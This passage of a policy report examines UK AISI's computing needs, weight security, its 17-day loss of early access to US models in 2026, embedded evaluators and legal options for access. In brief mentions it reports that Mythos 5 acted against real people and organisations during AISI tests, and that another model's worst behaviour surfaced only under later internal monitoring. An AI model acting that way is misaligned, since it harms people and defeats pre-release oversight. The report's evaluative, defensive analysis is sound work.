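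The Federation bases the size of the cluster on other researchers' suggestion that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to test leading models. The table estimates what those chips would cost and what they could do, assuming that each has the memory of an H100 and costs about $33,000, the University of Bristol's valuation of the similar chips in Isambard-AI.

| | 128 chips | 512 chips |
|---|---|---|
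| Purchase price | $4.3 million | $17 million |
| Renting the same number of ordinary cloud chips for a year | $2.2 million | $9 million |
| Total memory | 10 TB | 41 TB |
| Full fine-tuning of a trillion-weight model (16 TB) | No | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning of Kimi K3 (45 TB) | No | No |

Even the larger cluster would take up only about 6% of the highest set-up estimate. Newer chips have more memory and cost more, but 512 of them at three times the price would still take up less than a fifth. Most of the set-up money would therefore go on other things, such as the building, its protection and the research needed to reach a level of security that no data centre has yet achieved.

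The Federation expects the centre to recruit 80 to 150 technical staff. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per post, they would cost $28–53 million a year, or a third to two-fifths of the annual budget. The rest of the budget would have to cover support staff, the secure site, computing and outside research. About half of all staff would do technical research and nearly a third would work on security, including attempts to misuse models. These shares are rough because the midpoints of the Federation's ranges for the different groups add up to 110%.

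The Federation calls its totals initial estimates and compares them with the costs of existing institutions. Building a standard Energy Department supercomputing facility costs $400–600 million, and running the one at Oak Ridge costs $200–300 million a year. These comparisons make the proposal look affordable but are weak evidence that the estimates are right, because Oak Ridge's machines are far larger and an ordinary supercomputing centre does not have to reach Security Level 5. Nobody has built a data centre to that standard, so the cost could easily exceed the estimate.

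Setting up the facility would cost 15 to 27 times the US testing centre's present annual budget of $10 million. The Federation hoped construction would start 12 to 18 months after approval and the facility would be fully operating by early 2027. As of December 2026, Congress had not approved even the increase in the centre's budget to $27 million, so the facility cannot be fully operating by early 2027.

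### Why developers might refuse to hand over weights

A developer that places model weights on a government machine creates a second copy that somebody could steal. If several companies did the same, one building would hold the most valuable models in the country and become an obvious target for foreign spies. The Federation itself warns that holding weights at the centre would carry an unacceptable risk of theft unless the cluster were sufficiently secure.

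An employee could still walk out of an air-gapped facility with the weights on a disk. A trillion-weight model, at about a terabyte, fits on a drive smaller than a phone. The facility would have to control who enters, ban personal devices and require two people for any access to the weights. Developers might also worry about staff who later join a competitor.

Limiting how much data can leave the building would help prevent theft of a model's weights, because test results are far smaller than weights. The 2.5 million tokens of new text in a long hacking attempt come to about 10 megabytes, so the records of 1,000 attempts would take up 10 gigabytes. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, the facility could send out those records in ten days, while a thief would need nearly three years to take out a terabyte of weights.

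Developers would also like weights to be useless on any other machine. OPAQUE, a security software company, has proposed an open standard that ties a model's weights to approved hardware. However, its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, so a developer could hardly rely on it yet (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

AISI has a further reason for caution. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on companies' goodwill. If someone stole from its machines, AISI could lose that goodwill at every company at once.

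At least one developer has agreed to put a closed model on a government computer. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The project was meant as a research tool for the national laboratories' scientists, so it doesn't show that a developer would let government testers fine-tune a model or examine its internal activity. It is unclear whether any company has placed the weights of a leading closed model on machines run by AISI or the US testing centre.

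### Testing inside the company

If evaluators go to the developer, they can use the chips already there, and nobody has to make another copy of the weights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing the finished model is too late for some dangers. The attack on Hugging Face arose earlier in development, so a test shortly before release could not have caught it. Outsiders also need to see how a company uses and monitors its models internally, which they cannot learn from a copy of the weights in a government building. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it has been moving into this kind of work, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

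The developer's premises are not necessarily safe either, as the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed. The Federation also cites researchers at Gladstone AI, a consultancy on AI and national security, who think neither AI companies nor existing data centres could withstand a determined attack by a foreign state.

Secrecy is the main argument for a government facility. AISI has pointed out that state testers can draw on national-security information, and a government won't readily take nuclear secrets to a private company's offices. Evaluators also want to keep their questions from developers even when the content is less sensitive, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements do too little to protect evaluators' privacy.

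However, few tests need both the weights and secret material. Most hacking tests need neither, and AISI can run them from well-contained machines while the model stays on its developer's servers. The American agreements of May 2026 already provide a way to address classified questions that don't require access to the weights. The remaining work, such as fine-tuning a closed model on weapons data, is important but probably too rare now to justify spending $155 million before any developer has agreed to take part.

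A trial in one of the Energy Department's existing classified laboratories, which the Federation also suggests using in the meantime, would be a sensible first step. The 16 chips needed to train added weights on a trillion-weight model would cost about $530,000. A developer could start by lending an older model, since its theft would do less damage than the theft of its newest one.

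## The 17 days in 2026 when the UK institute lost early access to US models

AISI's riskiest hacking tests were still on hold when it met a second obstacle that better security could not remove. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. AISI got its early access back after 17 days. There is no sign that its staff, budget or supercomputer time shrank during that time, so the episode is a good test of how far public computing power can make up for losing early access to models.

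### Mythos 5.1

Access had already become less certain that month. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone could buy Fable 5.1, but only approved organisations could get Mythos 5.1, which allows more work on hacking and biology.

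AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its launch. The Financial Times broke the story, and Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called it the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. Its launch announcement said only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners, according to Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). The Cabinet Office avoided criticising the company and said the two still worked closely together. British officials privately feared that American developers were turning protectionist, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

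A restriction to US organisations does not fully explain why AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that Anthropic had also limited the earlier Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, yet AISI tested it. One difference was the July incident, in which Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations during AISI's tests. Anthropic paused some outside hacking evaluations afterwards. The pause may have contributed to the decision on Mythos 5.1, but there is no direct evidence of this.

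### The White House request

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico's report came two days later. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. It is unclear whether AISI had seen any of the three models before their release.

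The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and both developers declined to comment.

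The American reason makes some sense. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed those flaws, and an early review gives US agencies a head start. But testing at AISI does not give attackers access to the model unless something leaks. The claim of a consistent policy is also doubtful, because AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. That test fits the policy only if US agencies had finished reviewing Astra first, which is possible.

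A developer that refused the September request risked receiving an order instead. On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The government lifted the restriction on Fable 5 in July.

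On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account carried by The Straits Times, says developers could again share models with AISI before release. The White House did not immediately respond to Reuters. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change behind the scenes. It also lists Google DeepMind among the developers whose unreleased models AISI could test again, though the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

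The figure of 17 days comes from Cavanaugh and Camilleri and matches the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI may have lost access for longer. Butcher writes that the White House's instruction led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. If so, the instruction was in force by 1 September and lasted about 40 days. But AISI's test of Astra suggests that OpenAI was not under the same instruction at the start of the month.

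Even 17 days is more than twice as long as AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

### What AISI could still do

The White House had asked the companies to hold back new models. AISI presumably kept its special access to older ones, such as GPT-6 Astra. The table shows what AISI could do with a new model, and with its own chips, while the request was in force.

| Work | Possible? | Whose machines |
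|---|---|---|
| Testing and fine-tuning open-weight models | Yes | AISI's share of public supercomputers, or rented chips |
| Training its own small models for research | Yes | The same |
| Testing the safeguards of a closed model already on sale | Yes | The developer's, or a cloud company's |
| Measuring everything a closed model on sale can do | Only in part, because the safeguards block some tasks | The developer's, or a cloud company's |
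| Testing a new closed model before release | No | None available |
| Testing a new closed model with its safeguards off | No | None available |

The American review process did not threaten AISI's work on open-weight models. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the administration had met technology companies in August to settle how it would review advanced models before release, and the process applied only to closed ones. AISI's guaranteed supercomputer time was therefore as useful as before, but only for open-weight models, which trailed the best closed ones at hacking by several months.

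Fable 5.1 shows how much testing AISI could have done with money alone. It was on public sale and was the same model as Mythos 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives its price as $10 per million tokens for text it reads and $50 for text it writes, with a 75% cut in the price of text it has already processed. If the price of already processed text was the same fraction of the reading price as it is for Fable 5.2, it was $0.25 per million tokens. With the mix of tokens assumed earlier, a million tokens cost about $1.14. A test with 1,000 attempts at 50 million tokens each would have cost about $57,000, less than a thousandth of AISI's yearly funding.

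For that money, AISI would have learned how well Fable 5.1's safeguards worked. It would have learned much less about the model's hacking ability, because the safeguards are designed to block hacking. AISI's specialists might have got past them and reached the model behind Mythos 5.1. But getting a few forbidden answers is much easier than completing a network attack of several hundred steps, any of which the safeguards might interrupt. AISI had avoided this problem in July by testing Mythos 5 with the hacking filters off.

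AISI had no way to recover the lost time before release. According to Ticong, Anthropic gave AISI models at several stages of development in 2025, including versions the public never saw, as well as early safeguards and data on the classifiers that screen requests and answers. AISI looked for ways around these protections, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. A tester who buys access after the launch can still report weaknesses, but by then attackers can look for the same ones.

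AISI lost less hacking testing than the 17 days suggest, because its own pause on the riskiest tests lasted until about 1 October. It might not have run those tests in the first week even with full access. The request did more harm to work the pause didn't affect, such as tests of safeguards. It also made every later arrangement less certain, because the White House had shown it could easily interrupt access.

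### Agreements without legal force

AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and changing that would take an act of Parliament. It depends on voluntary agreements, such as the memorandum of understanding on safety research that it signed with Google DeepMind in December 2025. The two agreed to share models, data and ideas and to publish joint work. They planned to study subjects including how to monitor a model's written reasoning and how AI affects people's emotional wellbeing.

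An agreement like this makes access easier to arrange because it commits staff and sets expectations. But a memorandum of understanding is not normally enforceable in court. A developer could also honour a commitment to cooperate on research without submitting every new model in time for a full set of tests.

The US testing centre also relies on agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and that the parties have since updated them. But the US government, unlike the British government, can restrict where American developers send their models.

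If the US insists on going first, the time left for AISI depends on how quickly the US centre works. A slow first review could use up the whole period before a launch, even if nobody intended to exclude AISI. The US centre is short of money and senior staff. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted by The Next Web, called the exclusion over Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. More American computing power might speed up the review, but only if the centre also had the staff to run it.

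### What a developer controls after it says yes

A company that lets others test its closed model still makes many decisions about how they can use it. The decision most closely related to compute is how fast a tester may send text. Suppose a developer allowed one million tokens a minute, counting everything an agent rereads. The test of 1,000 attempts at 50 million tokens each would take almost 35 days, about twice as long as AISI's whole loss of access. Finishing it in four days would require a limit of about 8.7 million tokens a minute. Even thousands of idle chips at AISI's disposal in Bristol would not shorten the wait.

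The developer also chooses which version to provide. An early version may be weaker than the one released, and a late one leaves little time to fix problems. If the developer changes the model during a test, results from before and after the change may not be comparable. A good agreement would name the version, require the developer to keep it unchanged until the test ends, and let the tester test again if the final model is very different.

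The time allowed also varies widely. Some outside evaluators have had no access before release, some less than a week, and others more than 20 working days.

A developer that runs the model can normally record what the tester asks, which could expose secret test questions. The enclave trial with OpenMined was meant to address this risk. But shared records can also be useful. After the July incident, Anthropic used AISI's transcripts to study why Mythos 5 had acted as it did, and AISI published its own investigation at the same time. It is probably best for the tester to decide which records to hand over once the test is finished.

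The last of these controls is over publication. If a developer can delay or cut a report, buyers and other governments may learn of a danger too late or not at all. AISI can still tell ministers what it found, if its agreement allows this, so a limit on publishing matters less for a government tester than for a private one. It is unclear what AISI's agreements say about publishing or about telling ministers.

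The European Commission can set several of these terms by law, including response speed and logging, but AISI has to negotiate each of them. It has little leverage beyond the quality of its work and the developer's wish for good relations with the British government.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, the American non-profit whose software tasks AISI has used, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

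OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, and two American organisations that study how models work internally, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Closed models stay on the developer's machines, so these evaluators use the developer's computing power to run them. It is unclear how much the companies reserve for them, who pays for very long tests, or whether an evaluator's computing jobs can take priority over a company researcher's. These details matter because an evaluator with a staff pass and access to every document could still lack the chips to repeat an important experiment in the week before a launch.

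METR published its first results from the arrangement in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. No outsider with ordinary access could have made that estimate, however much computing power they had. METR also said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so the arrangement evidently did not stop it from criticizing the company.

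But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, and METR's conclusions were still published, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A government body with security clearances might be able to read the redacted parts, which would be a good reason to have one on site too.

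None of the evaluators in these two announcements is a government body. Their published findings help governments, but the evaluators have no duty to prioritise a minister's questions. Their foreign staff could also lose access because of American policy. The June directive covered any foreign national, and a similar order might exclude even a British evaluator working in San Francisco from a system.

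AISI could ask to embed its own staff at the companies. But sending even five specialists to each of three companies would take 15 people from a technical staff of a little over 100, and the White House could still object.

### Proposals for a British right of access

Critics of the voluntary system saw Mythos 5.1 as conclusive evidence against it. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, told his followers that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory, The Next Web reported.

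The Labour government has considered something similar. Its 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding. Two years later, the government has not introduced the bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

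On 12 October, the day after the news that access had been restored, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". According to Butcher, he was preparing to announce a measure that would tighten the rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. It would not give AISI a right to test models. By early December the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*.

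A bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor possible forerunners, according to Business Matters. Such bills seldom pass without government support. Even if this one did, a ban on development in Britain would do little to give AISI access to models that companies build in California.

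A law aimed at access would work better if it applied to models on sale in Britain. It could require the developer to give AISI a version with the safeguards off, enough tokens for long tests and a minimum number of days for testing. It would have covered Fable 5.1, through which AISI could have examined the abilities of Mythos 5.1. The law would have less power over a model that a company sells only to American customers or has not released.

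A legal duty to share models with AISI would also do little against a US ban. If US export controls forbade a developer from sharing a model with AISI and British law required it, the company could obey both only by keeping the model out of Britain. British businesses would then lose a product, and AISI would still have nothing to test. The duty might have helped with a request like September's, which was not a ban, because Anthropic and OpenAI could have told the White House that they had no choice. This benefit is modest, but it would require little from the government.

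Supporters of the voluntary approach can point out that Narayan's lobbying restored access faster than a bill would get through Parliament. Companies that cooperate willingly can also give more than a law is likely to specify, as Anthropic did when it provided early safeguards and classifier data. A developer that gives AISI access only because the law requires it could comply without explaining anything.

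The main difficulty in September, though, was that the developers also needed their own government's approval, not that they lacked goodwill towards AISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had argued even before Politico's report that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. To Washington, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models might look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride thinks any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", according to The Next Web. That seems too pessimistic now that access has returned, but the White House's intervention two weeks later supported his diagnosis. A British law could easily strengthen the suspicion he describes.

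### A shift away from pre-release tests

If neither goodwill nor law can guarantee early access, AISI could depend on it less. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers and regulators. Other national institutes already use AISI's free testing software, Inspect, which could become the standard. AISI could also set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and a national accreditation body could then certify firms that met them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggest research on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions, perhaps with ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research.

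Most of this needs modest computing power and no permission from an American company, so AISI could continue it through another interruption. But it differs from the work that has made AISI valuable. A certified British firm testing a hospital's AI system in 2028 will not discover that an unreleased model can break into the hospital's network. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching the technical staff, who would have to do the new work alongside their existing work.

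Another argument for change concerns the companies' own use of their models. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the American security think tank IST, argues that tests before release are still necessary but that control over AI cannot rest mainly on them. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Long tasks across connected systems are hard to reproduce in a day, and a larger token budget would only partly help.

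To follow IST's advice, AISI would need to see how a model behaves over weeks of real work at its developer. That takes deeper and longer access than a pre-release test, and the White House could cut off that access just as easily. AISI could study some of the same behaviour by running open-weight agents for weeks on its own chips, with its own staff as users. It would control every record and could publish what it liked, but the models would be less capable than the ones that prompted the concern.
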